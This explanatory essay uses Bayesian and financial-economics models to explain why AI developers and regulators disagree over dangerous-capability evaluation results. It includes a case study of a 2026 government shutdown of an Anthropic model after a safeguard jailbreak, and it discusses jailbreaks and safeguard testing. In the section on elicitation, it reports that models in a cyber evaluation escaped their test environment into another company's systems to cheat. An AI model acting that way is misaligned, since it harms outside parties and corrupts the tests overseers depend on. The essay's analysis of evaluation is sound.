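# Why developers and regulators draw opposite conclusions from the same dangerous capability evaluation

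## What an evaluation result is and how readers turn it into a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, such as by assisting a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and outside auditors and government institutes run their own. The results help determine who gets access to the model and what safeguards are in place.

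People who see the same result often disagree about what to do. A company may conclude that a model is fit for general release while an official concludes that it needs restricting, and sometimes the company is the more worried of the two. One side may have evidence that the other lacks, fear a different kind of mistake, or stand to make money. The two sides may also assume different things about how the test relates to real danger. This less obvious explanation comes from financial economics, where researchers developed it to explain why investors trade with each other on news they have all read.

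### What the tests measure

A model can be dangerous without misbehaving if it obediently helps someone who wants to do harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. That depends as much on the actor as on the model. A chatbot that explains uranium enrichment might help a state run its centrifuges better, but an ordinary person has no centrifuges to run. Ideally, evaluators would measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it, and marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools, but most tests measure something easier.

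The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Companies may compare a model's scores with those of human specialists, such as medical professionals who have attempted the same virology troubleshooting questions, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models have been rapidly overtaking such expert baselines. Passing a benchmark shows that a model has the knowledge tested, but not whether it can enable someone else to act on that knowledge.

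In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to act. Cybersecurity suits this kind of task because a model can work directly in a terminal. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry an attack on a mock network through many linked steps, from first entry to final goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges.

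Human uplift trials come closest to measuring what evaluators care about. Researchers randomly give some participants the model, leave the others with ordinary resources such as the internet, and compare the results. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the model group did, not 47%. But the participants only wrote the procedure and didn't carry it out. In a trial of mid-2025 models where 153 people attempted multistage work in a laboratory, researchers found no significant effect of AI.

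Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers cannot run one for every model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and found methodological difficulties at every stage of a study. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a well-run trial gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would struggle to get.

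Expert red-teaming depends more on judgement than a fixed set of questions does. Specialists play the attacker and try to get harmful help out of the model any way they can think of. They can follow up on a half-useful answer, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow, but this makes their findings hard to compare between models.

Developers combine these tests according to how capable they expect the model to be. For a weak model, showing that it scores below one they have already judged safe may be enough. For a stronger model, they ask experts what prevents a novice from making a weapon, such as a lack of laboratory skills, and test whether the model removes that obstacle. If it removes every obstacle the experts can name, developers may add safeguards as a precaution or simulate a large part of the attack from end to end.

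### What a published result leaves out

A result often reaches outside readers as a number or a ranking. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported as its main finding that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Kimi K3's rank, even if it had been first, would not settle whether a model at its level would help a criminal gang break into a hospital.

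Readers have to make several assumptions to draw conclusions about the world from a score, and the first is statistical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, ExecutiveGov reports, and the two may differ. NIST therefore wants evaluators to use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results.

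The questions may also not represent the ability the reader cares about. NIST gives the example of people saying "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. People make the same leap from a test score to "can help build a weapon". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a score predicts performance on other questions from the same set, whereas real tasks do not come from a standardised set.

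A score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance. A failure may only mean that nobody asked in the right way, while a success proves that the model can do at least that much. But successes can also be misleading. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The score was therefore worthless as a measure of how well the models could do the test, but anyone worried about hacking learned a good deal from the incident.

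According to CSIS, an evaluation should identify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the obstacle that the model weakens. It should also state the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill, the human and physical constraints that remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. A benchmark percentage provides almost none of this information, so readers have to supply the rest themselves.

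Official guidance is young. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft until March 2026. The equivalent for uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared only on 24 November, also as a draft. ("SI" is "super intelligence", which the US government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", to the discomfort of some experts whom Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, mentions.)

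### Who reads the result, and what they can do about it

The developer usually reads the result first and knows the most about how the test went. It has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards, or whether to keep testing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that tie these decisions to their test results.

An auditor is a body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. A prominent example is METR, an independent research group that built RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks used to compare models with human experts. An auditor decides what to conclude and what to tell the public, but it can only advise, and it depends on the developer for access to anything not yet public.

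The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it also works by persuasion. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It tests models before and after release and informs policymakers, and companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents this work with companies as a partnership.

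The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks under voluntary agreements and, like its counterpart, has an advisory role. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are among the companies that have agreed to testing before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

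The National Security Agency (NSA) became another American reader of evaluation results in the summer of 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, the NSA's director uses classified cyber benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order's section on frontier models authorises no compulsory licence or preclearance, but the order leaves intact any authority that other laws give federal departments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Outsiders would also have had trouble checking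 because the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models under the EU's AI Act, can compel developers to act. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce a risk, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can back these powers with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. The Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and it may not have the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power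 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work.

### From the result to the decision

Whatever their powers, all these readers must infer from the result whether the model is dangerous and decide whether to restrict it, and their reading has four parts. The evidence is the result and whatever else the reader knows about the test. The prior is the probability the reader gave to the model being dangerous before seeing the result. The likelihoods are the probabilities the reader gives to seeing that result if the model is dangerous and if it is not. The action threshold is the probability of danger above which the reader would restrict the model, and it depends on how bad the reader thinks a needless restriction would be compared with a harmful release.

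Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the prior with the likelihoods to give the posterior, the probability of danger after seeing the result. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(result, if dangerous) ÷ P(result, if not dangerous)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the result was equally probable either way, so it should not change the reader's view. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the result should worry them.

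Suppose that a developer and a regulator both start with a 10% estimate that a model is dangerous, and that both would restrict it at 25%. The model then passes an expert benchmark in virology. Both think a dangerous model would have a 90% chance of passing, but they disagree about harmless models. The developer puts the chance that a harmless model would pass at 60%, because it thinks a model can know a great deal of virology and still be little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. The regulator puts it at 10%, because it thinks expert knowledge is exactly what novices lack, so a model that couldn't help them would rarely do so well.

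For the developer, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/6, a probability of about 14%. For the regulator, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 1, a probability of 50%. The developer would release the model and the regulator would restrict it.

Suppose that out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those pass the evaluation. Of the 900 harmless models, the developer expects 540 to pass and the regulator expects 90. The developer therefore believes that 90 of the 630 models that pass are dangerous, while the regulator believes that 90 of 180 are.

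Nobody here has been careless or dishonest. The two share the evidence, the prior and the action threshold, and they even agree about how dangerous models behave. Their whole dispute is over the share of harmless models that would pass. With everything else fixed, the break-even figure is 30%, and anyone who puts it lower should restrict. Had the model failed the benchmark, both would have ended below 3% and there would have been no dispute to explain. The disagreement was there before the test, all the same, since the developer would have given a 63% chance of a pass and the regulator 18%. (The roles could just as well be the other way round. Nothing in the arithmetic makes developers the relaxed ones.)

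An outsider who saw only the two decisions could not tell why they differed. A regulator who shared the developer's likelihoods but started from a probability of 20% would have ended at 27% and restricted. A regulator who reached the same 14% as the developer but had an action threshold of 12% would also have restricted. A regulator who had seen a second, more worrying result in confidence might have done the same.

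The example is much simpler than real cases. Danger comes in degrees and depends on who has the model. If by "dangerous" the developer means "could help a novice" and the regulator means "could help a well-equipped state laboratory", they are assigning probabilities to different propositions, and no formula can reconcile them until they notice the difference. In practice, readers also rarely write down such probabilities and instead write capability thresholds and safety cases.

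A capability threshold is a level of ability, written into a company framework or a rule, that triggers extra safeguards. A common one is the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in creating and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It differs from an action threshold, which is a probability. A company can't directly observe whether its model has reached a capability threshold, so it has to judge from test results and decide how sure it needs to be. Two readers can therefore agree on the exact wording of a threshold before any test and still disagree about whether a given score shows that the model has reached it.

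A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It sets out each step from the test results to the conclusion so that critics can object to a specific step. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such arguments often assume that a model which does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. In Bayesian terms, the assumption is that a dangerous model has a low likelihood of producing a clean result. A reader who doubts this will find the same clean result much less reassuring.

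## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, drew opposite conclusions from a test of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks. The two sides disagreed about whether the public version kept users from accessing the underlying model's dangerous abilities. Neither doubted that the underlying model had such abilities, since Anthropic itself said it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

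### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block harmful requests. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

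Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards, and how much it unlocked became the subject of the dispute. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also hosts its models. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models.

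The government acted the next day. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic instead described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

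At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the directive would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

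The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier quarrel over a foreign telecommunications company, after Anthropic cut off the company's access to Mythos at the government's request. They also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

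### The open letter, the talks and the lifting of the controls

On 14 June a group of security professionals published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the AI security company Corridor, organised it. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do, and that the directive had taken the best tools away from defenders.

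Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by then, but the first round of talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. President Trump sounded relaxed before his officials did. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* quotes an interview published on 19 June in which Trump, asked whether he considered Anthropic a national security threat, said "not now, but a week ago, maybe". The controls lasted another 11 days. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem, while CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more.

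Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick based the decision on an official evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches people who are not supposed to have it. Fable 5 went back on general release on 1 July.

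*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms for lifting the restrictions, citing a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

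Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

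Neither side had to concede anything about the original finding. Lutnick's "now" is consistent with the view that the models had been a threat until Anthropic fixed them. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had only ever given access to routine defensive work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had also tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate and CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view of them was much closer to Anthropic's than the directive would suggest.

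### Who had seen the report

If officials and Anthropic were working from different evidence, that alone may explain their disagreement. Few people outside the companies and the government had read Amazon's written report. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who helped the Pentagon set up its programme to reward people who report software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it.

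| Reader | What they had seen | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration officials | Amazon's report, later also the government's own tests | From 11 June | Axios, Axios |
| Anthropic | The report and a demonstration of the technique; only "verbal evidence" from the government | By the evening of 12 June | Anthropic |
| Katie Moussouris | A copy of the report | By 13 June | Axios |
| Other signatories of the letter | Not the report, according to Moussouris | As of 15 June | Luta Security |
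| Alex Stamos | Had spoken with the technical staffs involved | By 16 June | Axios |
| Alex Stamos | Said that he had seen the research | By about 20 June | Gold |

Anthropic and the government probably had the same document on 12 June. The directive gave no specifics, so Anthropic could say only that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order.

Officials may also have had more evidence. At least five other companies called them on 11 and 12 June, Axios reported, and the government ran its own tests but did not publish the results. Even Amazon's role is unclear. According to *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, the Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised broad concerns about the most advanced models rather than anything specific to Anthropic. Thezvi suspected that the message had become garbled as it passed between executives and officials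 with no technical background.

The number of outsiders who had read the report is also uncertain. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins of PBS on 16 June that many experts who had seen it considered the government's response an overreaction. This is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's account from the day before, unless copies were spreading quickly.

Most of the signatories knew what other models can do but not what Amazon had found. Moussouris didn't think this weakened the letter, because her colleagues were staking their reputations on the view that, "whatever the paper says", it did not justify taking the models away from defenders. In Bayesian terms, they thought no result Amazon was likely to have obtained could move them past their action threshold.

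Over the following two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon, so by the end of June the main parties shared much more evidence than they had on the night of the shutdown. The outcome does not show whether this changed anyone's mind, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards in the meantime.

### What each side claimed

The public statements mix claims about what Amazon found with claims about what the findings meant, what harm a mistake would do, and why the other side acted as it did.

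The two sides barely contradicted each other about what Amazon found. Anthropic first described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Stamos had already mentioned such code in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). He also said that Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do what people fear from Mythos, which is to search an enormous body of software for hours, find many flaws and turn them into complete working attacks.

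Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Moussouris and Stamos agreed that the abilities were not unique to Fable. By 17 June, thezvi had seen nobody claim that Moussouris had the facts wrong.

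David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and former White House AI czar, made the strongest statement from the government's side. He found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could call "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" anything other than serious. This makes more sense as a claim about what Amazon's finding meant than about what Amazon found. On that reading, his point was that only the safeguards separated the public from Mythos, and someone had got through them. Taken literally, his statement would mean that Amazon had gained use of the weapon, which conflicts with everything that Anthropic, Moussouris and Stamos reported.

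Anthropic thought that getting past its classifiers in this way meant very little. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, and Anthropic classed Amazon's as minor. It also said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, testers will find one whether the safeguards are good or bad, and the likelihood ratio of such a finding is close to 1. Moussouris went further and denied that there had been any bypass, arguing that the model is meant to help defenders in this way.

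The comparison with GPT-5.5, an argument about marginal risk, did not persuade officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that Fable's answers were ordinary, because Fable itself is unusually capable. The best version of the argument, which thezvi sets out before rejecting it, compares Fable to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The escape is worrying even though the bear did little harm. Someone who thinks sound safeguards would rarely fail like this within days of a launch will give the finding a high likelihood ratio. No official stated such a ratio, so this is a reconstruction of their reasoning.

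thezvi accepted the point about the bear for many other cases and proposed an experiment to check it in this one. Take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Let one person attack it with Fable, using Amazon's technique, and let others try with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would expect Fable to give no advantage, while anyone who thought that the bear was out would expect a large one. The tests that Anthropic published can't settle this, because they show that weaker models could match what Fable did for Amazon, not what else Fable might have done.

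Each side talked mostly about the kind of mistake it feared. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Moussouris predicted that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defence, and the extra false alarms from the new classifier partly support that prediction. On the government's side, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to those of nuclear weapons.

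A person could accept Anthropic's reading of the evidence and still want Fable offline. In a blog post, thezvi dismissed the jailbreak as nonexistent but argued that Anthropic should have temporarily withdrawn the model when the government asked, so that companies would be in the habit of complying when a better-founded request came.

Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives, saying that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the company had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to the company denied that it had refused. The article's title is an administration official's verdict on Anthropic.

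Some people also suspected the government's motives. Earlier that year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the directive was connected to that dispute. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind it. Stamos said officials might have panicked over something they didn't fully understand or, less charitably, might have wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked.

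## The explanation from finance: same information, different likelihood models

Officials and Anthropic read the same account of the Fable jailbreak and reached opposite conclusions. Something similar happens in financial markets every day. When a company or a central bank announces news, everyone receives it at about the same time, and people then trade heavily with each other. *Volume, Volatility, and Public News Announcements* (Bollerslev, Li and Xue, 2018) examined 109 interest-rate announcements by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index was typically about four times as heavy in the half hour after an announcement as in the half hour before.

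This is odd because every trade needs both a buyer and a seller. If they held the same beliefs beforehand and read the same announcement, they should agree on what the share is worth, and neither should gain by trading. Some sellers need cash and some buyers are rebalancing their savings, but Bollerslev and colleagues, citing similar arguments in Hong and Stein (2007), *Disagreement and the Stock Market*, think these motives are too small to explain so much trade, especially when the price hardly moves.

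### Why people with shared beliefs should not trade

Perhaps some traders simply know things that others don't. Two theorems show that private information isn't enough by itself.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from a common prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because it requires that each person know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey of the work that followed, describes Aumann's result as a theorem about "like minded" people.

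To prove this by contradiction, suppose it is common knowledge that a developer puts the probability of danger at 14% and a regulator puts it at 50%. Their common knowledge limits the world to a set of possible situations. The developer must arrive at 14% whatever private evidence it might have received within that set, since otherwise its estimate would not be common knowledge. The average over the whole set, calculated from the prior, is therefore also 14%. By the same argument, the regulator's average is 50%. But both averages come from the same prior and the same set, so they must be equal. The two different estimates therefore can't be common knowledge.

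In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey derived the consequence for markets, which economists call the no-trade theorem. Suppose that traders dislike risk, have already made all the trades they wanted, and then receive new information, some of it private. If they share a prior, interpret evidence in the same way and update by Bayes' rule, the new information gives them no reason to trade again. An offer to sell is bad news about the share, and a buyer who understands this will lower their estimate until the offer no longer looks attractive. Yet people do trade, even in prediction markets, where they have little reason to trade other than their information. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, conclude that the participants can't all be Bayesians with a common model and a common prior.

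"Common prior" has a broad meaning in these theorems. Aumann's prior covers everything a person is uncertain about, including how the evidence comes about. In the virology example, the developer and the regulator initially agreed about the danger but disagreed about the test, so they had no common prior in Aumann's sense. His theorem therefore allows them to end up at 14% and 50% even if they fully know each other's views. The finance papers that follow use the phrase more narrowly, for beliefs about what an asset is worth.

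### Traders who agree on everything except what the news means

Harris and Raviv (1993), in *Differences of Opinion Make a Horse Race*, built one of the first differences-of-opinion models. Their traders share prior beliefs and see the same news, and differ only in the likelihoods they use to interpret it.

An example shows how this produces trade. Two groups of traders both give a company a 50% chance of being sound, and every month it publishes a report that is either good or bad. The first group thinks a sound company is four times as likely as a failing one to publish a good report, and a failing one is four times as likely to publish a bad report. The second group thinks both are only twice as likely. One good report raises the first group's estimate to 80% and the second's to 67%, so the first group buys shares from the second. If bad reports later outnumber good ones by one, the estimates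 fall to 20% and 33%, and the second group buys the shares back. The groups always agree on whether a report is good news, but they trade whenever the majority of reports switches between good and bad.

Harris and Raviv's model makes predictions about prices and volume. Large price changes should coincide with heavy trading. Price rises should tend to precede falls, and vice versa. Heavy trading should also tend to follow heavy trading. The small example helps illustrate the first and last predictions. A report moves the first group's estimate most when the balance is close to even, which is also when the shares change hands. From an even balance, one good report raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, while a second adds only another 14 points. If the balance is close to even this month, it probably will be next month too.

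In the virology example, too, the pass worried both readers, and they differed only in how much. But sometimes one reader finds a result reassuring while another finds it alarming. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (Kuhle, 2024) describes how some traders expect share prices to rise when a central bank cuts interest rates, while others take the cut as a sign that the economy is weak.

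Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, developed a model that allows for this. The public signal equals the true value plus an error:

signal = true value + error

Investors all see the same signal but disagree about its average error. An investor who thinks a company's accountants overstate its profits expects a positive error and adjusts the announced figure down, while one who thinks they are too cautious adjusts it up.

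To see what an investor ends up believing, write *m* for their prior estimate of the true value and *s* for its precision, which is one divided by the variance and measures how sure they are. Write *y* for the signal, *μ* for the error they expect on average, and *h* for the precision of the signal. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves, one centred on *m* and the other on the corrected signal, *y* − *μ*. The product peaks at the value *u* where the pulls of the two curves balance:

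s(m − u) + h(y − μ − u) = 0

Solving for *u* gives the posterior mean, which is an average of the prior estimate and the corrected signal, weighted by their precisions:

posterior mean = [s × m + h × (y − μ)] ÷ (s + h)

Subtracting the prior estimate from both sides shows how far the investor moves:

change in estimate = [h ÷ (s + h)] × [y − (m + μ)]

An investor expects the signal to be *m* + *μ*. Their estimate rises if the actual signal is higher and falls if it is lower. Two investors with the same prior estimate but different opinions about the error expect different signals, so if the actual signal falls between those two expectations, one revises upwards and the other downwards.

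### One score and two conclusions

The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous capability evaluation if danger is a matter of degree. Suppose a developer and a regulator both rate a model's danger at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100 before the test, and both would restrict any model they rated above 50. The model then scores 60 on the evaluation, which uses the same scale. Both trust the test about as much as their earlier estimate, so they give the two equal weight.

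The developer thinks the test overstates danger by 25 points, perhaps because it consists of written questions and an attacker would also need a laboratory. The regulator thinks the test understates danger by 10 points, perhaps because the testers had a week to elicit the model's best performance and an attacker would have months. The table also includes a third reader, who takes the score at face value.

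| Reader | Error they expect | Score they expected | Score after correction | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +25 | 70 | 35 | 40 |
| Reader who takes the score at face value | 0 | 45 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Regulator | −10 | 35 | 70 | 57.5 |

The developer ends at 40 and releases the model, while the regulator ends at 57.5 and restricts it. To the regulator, the developer may seem to have ignored the result, since the score was 15 points above the estimate they had both started from and the developer became less worried. But the developer had expected a score of 70, so 60 came as a relief. The regulator had expected 35. Any score between 35 and 70 would have moved them in opposite directions. (The disputed band, the range of results on which they would decide differently, is not the same range, because it also depends on the limit of 50.)

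Anthropic's calm about the Fable jailbreak fits this pattern fairly well, since the company thought testers would find a narrow jailbreak in any safeguard.

A more precise test can widen the disagreement. The gap between the two estimates equals the weight on the score times the 35-point difference between the two readers' opinions about its error. With equal weights, the gap is 17.5 points. Suppose the testers triple the number of questions and repeat every run, and both readers now give the score 80% of the weight. The developer's estimate moves to 37 and the regulator's to 65, a gap of 28 points. The extra testing reduces the random noise in the score, which the readers already agreed about, but they still disagree about the bias, and each now applies a different correction with greater confidence.

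The example makes both readers more stubborn than they should be. A score of 60 is closer to the 70 the developer expected than to the 35 the regulator expected, and an open-minded regulator would count that as some evidence that the test tends to score too high. In the simple version of the model, investors never revise their opinions about the error. Whether people do so in practice depends on how often they can compare a forecast with an outcome.

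### What trading data show

Economists can't see investors' likelihoods, so they look for traces of them in trading. Kandel and Pearson's model implies a simple relation between volume and price when there are two groups of traders:

volume = |β₀ + β₁ × price change|

The term *β₀* grows with the difference between the errors that the two groups expect, and *β₁* with the difference in how sure they were before the news. If everyone interprets the news the same way, *β₀* is zero, and volume should be proportional to the size of the price change. Kim and Verrecchia (1991) had already worked out such a case in *Trading Volume and Price Reactions to Public Announcements*. If the two groups interpret the news differently, they may trade heavily even when the price doesn't change. For example, half the market might decide that a share priced at 100 is now worth 105, and the other half that it is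 worth 95. The optimists then buy from the pessimists at about 100.

Kandel and Pearson found this pattern in daily data. Earnings announcements set off significant abnormal trading even when the share price barely changed, according to the summary of their result in *The more we know, the less we agree*, a later test of a rival theory.

They also examined brokers' analysts, who publish forecasts of company earnings and revise them after an announcement. Forecasts are more direct evidence of what someone believes than trades are. Suppose that one analyst forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share and another $2.20. If they interpret an announcement in the same way, each should move part of the way towards the same figure. Both forecasts may rise, both may fall, or they may move towards each other, but they can't move apart to $1.90 and $2.30. Kandel and Pearson concluded that the revisions in their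 data did not fit the hypothesis that analysts interpret announcements identically.

In *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, Bamber, Barron and Stober (1999) combined the two kinds of evidence, using American data from 1984 to 1994. They measured differences in interpretation by how analysts revised their annual earnings forecasts after seeing one quarter's results. The quarter is part of the year, so analysts who agree about what it means should change their annual forecasts accordingly. Bamber and colleagues found that these differences help to explain the trading that accompanies small price changes, as Kandel and Pearson had argued. Such trading could have had other causes, but the forecasts link it to disagreement about the news.

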